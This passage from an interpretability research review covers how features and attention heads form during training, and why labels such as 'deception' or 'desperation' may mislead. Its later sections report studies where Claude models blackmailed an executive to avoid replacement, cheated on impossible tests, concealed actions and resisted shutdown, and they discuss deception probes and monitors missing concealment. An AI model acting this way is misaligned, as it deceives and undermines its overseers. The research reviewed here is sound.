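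The labels were a poor guide to which of the 51 features mattered. A language model had labelled each feature from the tokens that activated it most. It was fairly confident about 32 of them, including features for opening words such as "Although" and "However". The other 19 responded to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, symbols that replace unreadable text, and similar scraps. Removing the 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17). Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, although the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55).

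Bayazit and colleagues noticed something similar with a different method. Features that affected a task at an early checkpoint and at the last one, but not in between, were generally harder to interpret than the rest. They often responded to punctuation, line breaks or seemingly random tokens. A researcher who studies only features with clear labels could easily miss components that the model depends on throughout training.

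Stecher and colleagues also found that a feature's response and its effect develop at different speeds. The long-lived features responded to much the same text at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions, which determine their effect on later layers, kept changing. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the finished version of the smaller model raised its loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features did. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since the later layers had also changed and could no longer use the old directions. Still, an early checkpoint may be good evidence of what a feature in the finished network responds to but poor evidence of its causal effect.

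Stecher and colleagues describe the early period as a kind of selection, in which broadly active features survive because they receive more training signal, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active in the random starting network, so training strengthened these rather than creating them. None of the experiments tested whether a feature would still last if it were prevented from being useful.

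### Learning order and the size of a feature's signal

Many methods for studying finished networks favour features that account for a large share of the variation in a network's activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a large share means a feature is important. They trained small networks to output two unrelated facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each fact had its own output, and after training both outputs were always correct on new lists.

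Although the two were equally important to the task, the easy feature took up far more of the variation in the last layer before the output. An invented example shows how this is possible. Let e and h each be +1 or −1, and let a layer represent them as

activity = (3e, h)

The easy feature has a variance of 9 and the hard one has a variance of 1, so they account for 90% and 10% of the total. Yet the network can recover either feature perfectly from the sign of its number. An analyst who kept only the larger number would conclude that the layer represents one feature.

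Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in the trained networks. Researchers often simplify activity by keeping only its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. With two components, a network's output was still perfect on the easy fact but no better than chance on the hard one, and improving on chance took at least four. Sparse autoencoders may share this bias, because they are trained to minimise squared error, which favours reconstructing the largest signals.

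Part of the gap arose because networks normally learned the easy fact first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard fact first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation. The rest of the gap seems to have arisen because a network can compute the hard fact in many ways. When the researchers counted every pattern in the four relevant entries, and not only whether their sum was odd, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard fact first. Two networks can therefore behave alike but represent the same features with different strengths because they learned them in a different order.

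A causal test on the finished network is enough to correct the mistaken reading. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activity along each feature's direction and could reverse the network's answer about either fact without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as in the invented example, where reversing e requires moving the first number by 6 and reversing h requires moving the second by only 2. Manipulating the order of training also explained why the sizes differ, and showed that such differences may reflect how a network learned.

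Inferring the order of learning from the size of a signal would be risky. With Adam, a common training algorithm, randomly switching off some neurons during training could slightly reverse the usual bias. In one set of image experiments, ResNets devoted more of their activity to an object's shape than to its colour, although they had learned colour first.

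## Cases where training history points to the wrong function

An accurate account of how a component formed can still suggest the wrong function for it in the finished network. Later training may change the component's role, and training on the same task may produce different mechanisms in different networks.

### Heads that begin by copying

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will usually write "small". Researchers call this few-shot in-context learning and have proposed two mechanisms for it, both of which depend on attention heads.

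Induction heads copy from earlier text, so after A B … A they make B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the heads formed abruptly in the 2022 paper's models, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models became much better at using earlier text in the same period.

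Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt ("hot: short, tall: cold, big:") so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the right answer, "small", becomes more likely, the average is supplying information about the task that the prompt lacks. Copying could not produce "small", because the word does not appear in the prompt.

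Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The measures were still correlated, and in most models function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

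This correlation affected the ablations. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when the researchers spared any head that was also a top function-vector head, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage, even when the researchers spared the top induction heads.

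The earlier claim about induction heads was based instead on how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Both groups of researchers called what they measured in-context learning, so part of the disagreement was about which capacity they were explaining.

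Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

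Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared. Someone with the training record only up to step 10,000 could reasonably have labelled one of these heads "copies repeated text" and credited it with the model's few-shot learning, but that label would be out of date by the end of training.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once, and that their induction scores fall because their attention is divided, but they point out that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal to few-shot accuracy. That objection is fair, but neither explanation is firmly established. Nobody tested whether function-vector heads would still form if induction heads were prevented from forming, and some function-vector heads had low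 induction scores throughout training.

In 1982, the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a trait that is useful now but that natural selection did not shape for its present use. Feathers are a common example, since they may have kept animals warm before any animal flew with them. The comparison with attention heads is imperfect because gradient descent kept adjusting these heads for more than 120,000 steps after function-vector heads appeared, so it probably selected them for their new role as well. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that only recent selection determines a trait's function. On that view, the function of these heads is to carry information about the task. If their origin determined their function instead, it would be to copy.

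A head can also stop copying during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested for induction heads at ten checkpoints in each of three models. Of the heads that passed either when the copying ability first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads later lost the induction pattern. Removing them reduced accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the ability first appeared, but had no measurable effect at the end of training, when they attended mainly to the first token of the text.

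In another model, OLMoE, one head's attention to the token after the earlier occurrence fell from 156 times the baseline to about the baseline, yet removing the head from the finished model lowered performance by 3.1 points. The head had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is another step in the same mechanism. The record of attention patterns showed that all these heads had stopped showing the induction pattern, but only ablation showed which of them still contributed to induction. Role changes may be common, since *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) also reports heads changing from inactive to specialised and back during training.

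### Two ways to add on a clock

People often know little about a network's training except the task, and one task may allow several mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. The networks worked with 59 numbers and usually represented them as points around circles. In a simpler example with 12 numbers, 8 + 6 = 2, and the number n sits at an angle of 30n degrees.

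The method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60°, the position of 2.

The other method, which they call the Pizza, averages the two positions instead:

8 is at (−0.50, −0.87)
6 is at (−1.00, 0.00)
average = (−0.75, −0.43)

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through 1, the centre and 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can determine the answer from the line. Each of the other answers has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza.

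The two methods differ on pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. All the lines cross there, so the Pizza cannot tell whether the answer is 8 or 10. The Clock has no such difficulty, because 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8. In the idealised versions, the score for the right answer is

Clock: 1
Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))|

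The Pizza's score is 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0 for 1 + 7. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and a network can combine several circles so that pairs with low scores on one have higher scores on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a network whose attention they had fixed as uniform, and the Clock pattern in one with ordinary attention. When they varied the mix of the two kinds of attention, the method changed fairly abruptly from one to the other. Both networks learned the same task perfectly, so knowing only that they were trained to add does not show which method each one used. A record that also included the network's design would have helped.

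Later work casts doubt on the distinction. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed the neurons of the same two networks in groups instead of one by one. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks with the two kinds of attention were also almost indistinguishable. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

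*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. In both networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network combines the groups' results. The paper also reports low-level differences between the two networks. Whether they use one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is, so they are no longer a clear example of two algorithms for one task.

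There is better evidence that networks trained the same way can spread a computation over different numbers of units. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. The researchers replaced the activity of some units with activity from a different input, and looked for the smallest set of units that would change the answer to match that input more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

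They also tested five language models that differed only in their random seeds. On the task of naming the right person in a sentence, with a threshold of 95%, some models needed two attention heads and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A tiny change near the threshold can alter these counts, so they do not prove that the models use different algorithms. But a researcher who identifies a head's role in one model cannot assume that another model trained the same way has a matching head.

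### What later training does with old components

After pretraining and fine-tuning a chatbot, developers often add reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each stage starts from the components the previous one left.

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the components behind this switch existed before the model was trained on human ratings. This counts against the explanation that the training built them to agree with users, although raters do sometimes prefer agreement.

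In three models, the researchers reset the activity of eight attention heads to what it had been without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for such heads into the fine-tuned model hardly changed how often it followed the hint. Most pretrained models also followed hints in plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly even without a hint, which left few right answers for a hint to change. Comparing the models only in chat format would make it look as though later training had created the behaviour.

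Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. Afterward, in chat format, it followed hints at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The final reinforcement learning stage made hints more influential in 12 of 13 tests. In two models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

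These results are good evidence that later training mostly changed when and how strongly the models used existing heads. However, the researchers copied only some of the heads' weights, and the heads contributed only modestly to agreement outside multiple-choice questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise found that in Llama 3.1 8B, later training amplified heads that carry a user's stated opinion but left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged.

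Fine-tuning can also give an existing feature a new effect. Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. They ran the original Llama on the reasoning model's text and found a direction in its activity that was typical of the moments shortly before backtracking. Steering the reasoning model along this direction made it backtrack, but steering the original Llama along it did not. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it is probably one of several signals involved.

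How much a model reuses from pretraining may depend on the training method. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a pretrained model wrote the text and a reasoning model guided it. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the hybrid used that model's activity to select one of 5 to 15 steering directions for the pretrained model. The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the pretrained and reasoning models for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four fine-tuned on another model's reasoning.

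Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning adds new ones. Their evidence supports the first conclusion well, although the hybrids still relied on the reasoning model to choose when to use the mechanisms. The evidence for the second is weaker, because a few steering directions may have failed to bring out existing mechanisms. The second conclusion is compatible with Ward and colleagues' finding, since a new backtracking mechanism could take an old direction as its input.

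Other studies also find a mixture of old and new:

- *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought models' answers into line with a direction for truth that the pretrained models already had.
- *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found new circuits after fine-tuning on mathematical tasks that the pretrained models did badly. Changed connections between components mattered more than changes in which components took part.
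- *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that fine-tuning for reasoning reorganises a model's activity as a whole.
- *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined next-word models that developers had retrained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The models kept old circuits for tasks that still suited them and relied more on early layers for tasks that required the whole text.

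A component can become less important even if the kind of training objective doesn't change. OLMo-2-1B finished its pretraining on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much the model depended on its circuit for naming the right person in a sentence. This dependence was 50% to 70% for most of pretraining, but 9% to 13% after the last phase. Other components had presumably taken over much of the task.

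The answer to "What was this component trained for?" can therefore differ between training stages. Pretraining explains why the heads that follow hints exist. Fine-tuning on conversations explains why they respond to hints in chats, and reinforcement learning helps explain how strongly those hints affect the answer. A selected-effect theory has to specify which of these facts determines the heads' function.

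The difficulty remains even if we count only recent selection. The last stage of training may leave a component unchanged because changing it would not improve the score, rather than because the component helps. It may also strengthen a behaviour by changing the input a component receives from other layers, in which case training selected the behaviour without necessarily acting on the component itself. A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by naming the stage, as in "pretraining kept this head because it helped to predict text with hints in it", and testing that claim.

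The training stage a developer blames also affects how they try to fix the behaviour. A developer who blamed the raters might stop rewarding agreement, but Gupta and colleagues' experiment suggests that 200 neutral examples could still be enough to elicit the behaviour.

### From a model's objective to its parts

A model's training objective does not establish what each of its parts does. The loss depends only on the final output, so a part in the middle of the network can lower it by doing anything that later parts can use. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that a part only predicts words because the model was trained to predict the next word. Similarly, natural selection favours traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and a kidney helps by filtering blood.

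The earlier head that induction heads depend on is one such part. It records which token came before each position, and that record does not by itself favour any next word. Function-vector heads carry information about a task, and later layers apply that information to a new word. In all but one of Yin and Steinhardt's models, adding this information to a prompt with shuffled answers restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

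The direction that leads to backtracking is an especially clear case because Ward and colleagues tested the simple explanation, that the direction directly raises the scores of words such as "wait" and "but". They found that it did not. Directions from later layers did raise those scores but were less effective at making the model backtrack.

Some parts of a language model do little more than promote particular words. Liu and Deng found this for many features in late layers by examining the features' weights, and the training objective alone would not have supported that conclusion. Describing a model as trained to predict the next word is also incomplete for most chatbots, because later stages of training reward other things.

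A more careful version of the argument, without the word "only", is that if pretraining selected a component for some effect, that effect must have helped the model predict text. Some evidence supports taking the objective this seriously. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) describes research in which a model's pretraining loss predicts its abilities better than its parameter count does.

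An invented example shows how the careful version can rule out a claim. Suppose that after a certain question, 70% of the training texts give a popular wrong answer and 30% give the right one. If the model assigns those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.61

Now suppose that a component always raises the probability of the right answer to 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the wrong one. The average loss becomes

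−0.7 × ln 0.1 − 0.3 × ln 0.9 = 1.64

Pretraining on these texts would discourage that effect. If the finished model favours the right answer here, the researcher should look for another explanation, such as later training or a benefit on other questions.

Pretraining could still preserve components that carry the right answer. Suppose the right answers all come from textbooks and the wrong ones from internet forums. A model that could tell the two kinds of text apart, and had both answers available, could bring its loss on this question close to zero. Pretraining could then select one component for supplying the right answer and another for recognising textbooks. The objective limits which effects pretraining could have favoured, but the researcher still has to find out what each component does.

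If a model was trained further after pretraining, the researcher has to repeat the argument with the score used at each stage. Training for Tulu 3, one of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program had verified as correct. That reward would favour a component that promotes the right answer, even if most of the pretraining text gave a wrong one.

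## Moving from a feature's function to claims about a model's mental states

Interpretability researchers give some features names that describe people's minds, such as "deception", "reasoning" and "desperation". A researcher may know what such a feature does, and even which stage of training kept it, without knowing anything about the model's mental state. Going from "this feature is active on text about deception" to "the model is deceiving" takes several inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

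### From text about deception to a model that deceives

Suppose the passages on which a feature is most active all show people lying. The feature may respond to the topic of deception, or only to words that are common in such passages, such as "betray" and "secretly". To find out which, a researcher can test the feature on passages about lying that don't use those words, and on passages that use them but involve no deception.

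A feature that responds to the topic of deception may not represent deception itself. To do that, it would have to track whether somebody is misleading somebody else, so it would be more active on a liar's speech than on a dictionary entry for "fraud".

Even a feature that tracks deception may not indicate who is deceiving whom. A model that summarises *Othello* has to represent that Iago is deceiving Othello. The same feature could be active when the assistant tells a user something false. A researcher who saw only the feature's activity could not tell the two cases apart.

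The model may also represent Iago's deception without acting on it, or use that representation only to describe him correctly. To show that the feature guides the assistant's conduct, a researcher has to change the feature's activity and find that this changes how often the assistant misleads users.

A deception feature may be active even when the model is not deceiving anyone. If a user asks for a con artist's sales pitch, the feature could help the model write false statements that mislead nobody. Deceiving someone ordinarily means saying something you take to be false in order to make them believe it. The model would need information that contradicts its statement, and it would have to make the statement because of the effect on the listener's beliefs. The feature's activity establishes neither. A model might also meet both conditions without activating such a feature, just as people sometimes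 deceive others without thinking of it as deception.

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on text that contains falsehoods but no intent to deceive. In these examples, the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", speaking as a medieval peasant, translating a deceptive line, or reciting one as an actor in rehearsal. The probes often classified these harmless texts as deceptive, apparently because they were responding to falsehood or to the kind of scene in which people lie.

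### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described a similar mistake in his 1976 article "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and then found it easy to believe that the programs understood things and had goals. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" (a mnemonic is a name that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for). He suggested renaming UNDERSTAND to G0034 and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

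The programmers McDermott criticized named procedures after what they hoped the procedures would do. Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position, because they label a feature only after looking at its activity. But that activity usually supports only the claim that the feature responds to a certain topic, and a reader who sees the label "deception" can easily assume that the model intends to deceive. McDermott's remedy still works here, since a writer can replace the label with "feature 4,127" throughout an argument and check whether the conclusion about deception still follows.

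Researchers have become more likely to describe models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of a word such as "model". Between 2007 and 2022, the share of computational linguistics abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5% to 11%. Interpretability was among the topics with the highest shares. These figures don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong, since a claim such as "the model knows the answer" may be well supported. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human comparisons have been useful and want researchers to develop other approaches alongside them.

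### Features that respond to the phrases of reasoning

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on other text, and the "reasoning" label can already be wrong at this first step. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six models and then tried to prove the labels wrong. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity.

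They first inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations for which the main results give a breakdown, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

A language model tested 248 of the features that did not react. For each one, it guessed what the feature responded to, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. It found counterexamples of both kinds for every feature and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

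Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Solutions share a few stock phrases but differ in nearly everything else, and the autoencoder's penalty favours what they share. In an invented example, let a stock phrase contribute 3 units along one direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.3 units along each of 100 others. The two contributions have the same overall length, because

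√(100 × 0.3²) = 3

Now suppose the loss is the squared error plus 0.8 times the sum of the strengths. If the directions are at right angles, the best strength for each entry is its contribution minus 0.4, or zero if that would be negative. The phrase entry then has a strength of 2.6, and all 100 reasoning entries have a strength of zero. The dictionary therefore misses the reasoning even though it is still in the model.

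It is striking that all 248 features failed, but a search that makes up to ten attempts to disprove a label might also reject many good labels. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels would show how demanding it is. The results also do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

As a further check, they amplified three features in one model. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% for the three features. On difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Amplifying a feature that carried out reasoning might be expected to raise accuracy, but strong enough amplification can damage any computation, so the drops are weak evidence about what the features represent.

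### Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A study of emotions at Anthropic goes much further along the steps. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, 205,200 in all, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. The vector for an emotion is

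average activity on its stories − average activity across all emotions

The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and removed directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for pain and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active in later layers if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The vectors also tracked the emotional tone of whoever was speaking. Their activity at the colon just before the assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87) better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

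But the vectors are not specific to the assistant. The model used much the same directions for the current speaker's emotions whether that speaker was the user, the assistant or a character called "Person 1", and a different set for the other speaker's emotions. The researchers also did not find a lasting emotional state. They trained a separate classifier to detect emotions that a character had but was not expressing. It did well on dialogues similar to those it was trained on, but on natural documents it was most active on passages with little emotional content. They conclude that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and that the model may retrieve earlier emotions through attention when they are relevant.

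To test whether the vectors guide the model's actions, the researchers steered an early version of it in a scenario where it acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The steering strengths below are fractions of the activation vector's usual length.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
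| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |

In a different set of experiments, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Steering from −0.1 to +0.1 along "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Steering over the same range along "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. Other vectors affected the model's stated preferences among activities.

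These effects are large, and they depend on the emotion. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced blackmail, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. For these behaviours, Sofroniew and colleagues have good evidence that the vectors influence what the assistant does.

### What "functional" means

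Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that the model's representations of emotion concepts help to produce. This is a causal-role sense of "functional". They also suggest that these mechanisms could be more than "vestigial holdovers from pretraining" and could have adapted to guide the assistant, but their steering experiments do not test that.

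*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) uses a weaker definition, under which an emotion vector is functional if adding it to the activations changes behaviour. A direction for coffee would also meet this definition, so calling a vector "functional" in this sense means only that steering with it works.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust defends a functional definition of emotion by comparing it with memory. People experience remembering, but a laptop has memory because it stores information for later use. She would still prefer a different word to prevent confusion, though she thinks better options are hard to find. Her comparison shows that a mental word can be used without implying experience. But a functional definition suits memory better than emotion, because storing and retrieving information is most of what memory does. Human emotions usually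 persist, belong to one person and involve the body, and the vectors lack most of these features.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) asks when functional emotional states are "owned by an agent" and organised into a character. Causal influence alone doesn't answer that, because a direction that changes the assistant's behaviour might represent the assistant's emotion, the user's emotion or the mood of a story.

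Sofroniew and colleagues recommend reading their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour. They do not address whether a language model can have subjective experience. They say that many other representations probably contribute to blackmail and cheating, and that similar methods could find vectors for concepts such as hunger.

### Emotions or situations

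Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts that steering works but disputes what the vectors represent. The model may instead represent kinds of situation, such as an agent running out of options. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would capture only part of that representation. Steering with the vector would still work because of that overlap.

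Sofroniew and colleagues answer part of this objection by using the same 100 story topics for every emotion, so the "desperate" vector cannot simply represent eviction notices. But their prompt told the model to convey the emotion partly through the situation. A desperate tenant in a story probably has fewer options than a calm one, and averaging over topics would not remove that difference.

Peiris finds further evidence in Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. Yet the "desperate" vector, which represents a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its real attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem. The "hopeful"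 and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

Peiris gives a single explanation for all of this, which is that the situation changes. But people also feel relieved when they settle on a bad solution, and fear and desperation affect them differently although both are unpleasant. The pattern is evidence against sorting emotions only into good and bad, but much weaker evidence against emotions as such.

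Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but it stayed composed. This is weak evidence, since a desperate person can be composed too. At one point Peiris writes that this steering changed the tone of the output but not the model's behaviour, which reverses the original finding.

The stronger part of the case is that the emotion vectors may miss some concealment. In two other episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but it did not report emotion measurements. If the emotion vectors showed no change in those episodes, a monitor that tracked only desperation would have missed them.

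### Deception labels and reports of experience

Some researchers have used deception labels to interpret what models say about themselves. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to focus continuously on their own focus, then asked them what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six almost never described one after writing about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or when asked with no preparation. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, always described one when asked with no preparation.

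Berg and colleagues then tested whether such reports were role-play. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features whose labels included "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the same instruction about focus, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious. According to a summary by AE Studio, their employer, 96% of the answers were affirmative when they suppressed the features and 16% when they amplified them. AE Studio argues that if the reports were simple role-play, they should have become more common with the features amplified.

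That argument assumes that "conscious being" is the only role involved. The helpful assistant is also a role, and developers often train it to deny having experiences. Amplifying a role-play feature could therefore strengthen the denials, and suppressing it could weaken them.

The argument also depends on the labels. A feature that is active on passages about deception may have different effects when someone steers with it, as with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen. Suppressing the features might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. Asking the model both whether it is conscious and whether it lacks consciousness would help to rule that out, because a general tendency to say "yes" would lead it to answer "yes" to both.

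Even if the labels are right and suppressing the features makes the model more candid, it does not follow that its reports are true. Pretraining text consists largely of human writing, and a candid human who is asked whether they are conscious says yes. A model imitating such a person would also say yes, whether or not it had any experience to report. Berg and colleagues do not present their results as direct evidence of consciousness. The steering shows that these features influence the reports, but showing that the reports are honest would also require independent evidence about the state they describe.

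### The dispute over mental vocabulary

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues make a general case for caution. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- behavioural evidence, which establishes how often a model does something under stated conditions
- functional evidence, which establishes that the behaviour has an effect, such as misleading people, across a range of realistic settings
- causal-mechanistic evidence, which establishes why the behaviour happens, through interventions and tests of other explanations

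"Functional" here refers to the consequences of a behaviour, not an internal component's role. The three kinds of evidence are not successive steps, since a study can establish a mechanism without showing that it does any harm. The researchers complain that readers often take words such as "deception" to imply the third kind of evidence when a study has only the first.

Shutdown resistance is one example. Some models interfered with a mechanism for switching them off, and an early study interpreted this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Someone who trusted the label "self-preservation" would have expected clearer instructions to make little difference.

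A model can also appear to have a trait because of how the trait is measured. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues scored the same model outputs with several versions of an automatic judge, and the share classified as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were classified as misaligned. Researchers need to subtract a baseline like this when they attribute misalignment to a particular kind of harmful training.

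The best defence of mental vocabulary is that it sometimes lets researchers predict what a model will do. Before measuring either, Sofroniew and colleagues expected the "desperate" vector to be associated with more blackmail and the "calm" vector with less. Steering with the same two vectors also changed how often the model cheated on impossible coding tasks, which have little in common with blackmail except that a desperate person might do either. Someone who knew the "desperate" vector only as a list of numbers would have had no reason to expect it to affect both. As with Shea's monkey and its sense of number, the more general description covers cases that would otherwise look unrelated.

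Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept that words such as "deception" help researchers decide what to look for and explain risks to policymakers, and that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a model before anyone knows the mechanism. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, thinks the emotion experiments show that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models.

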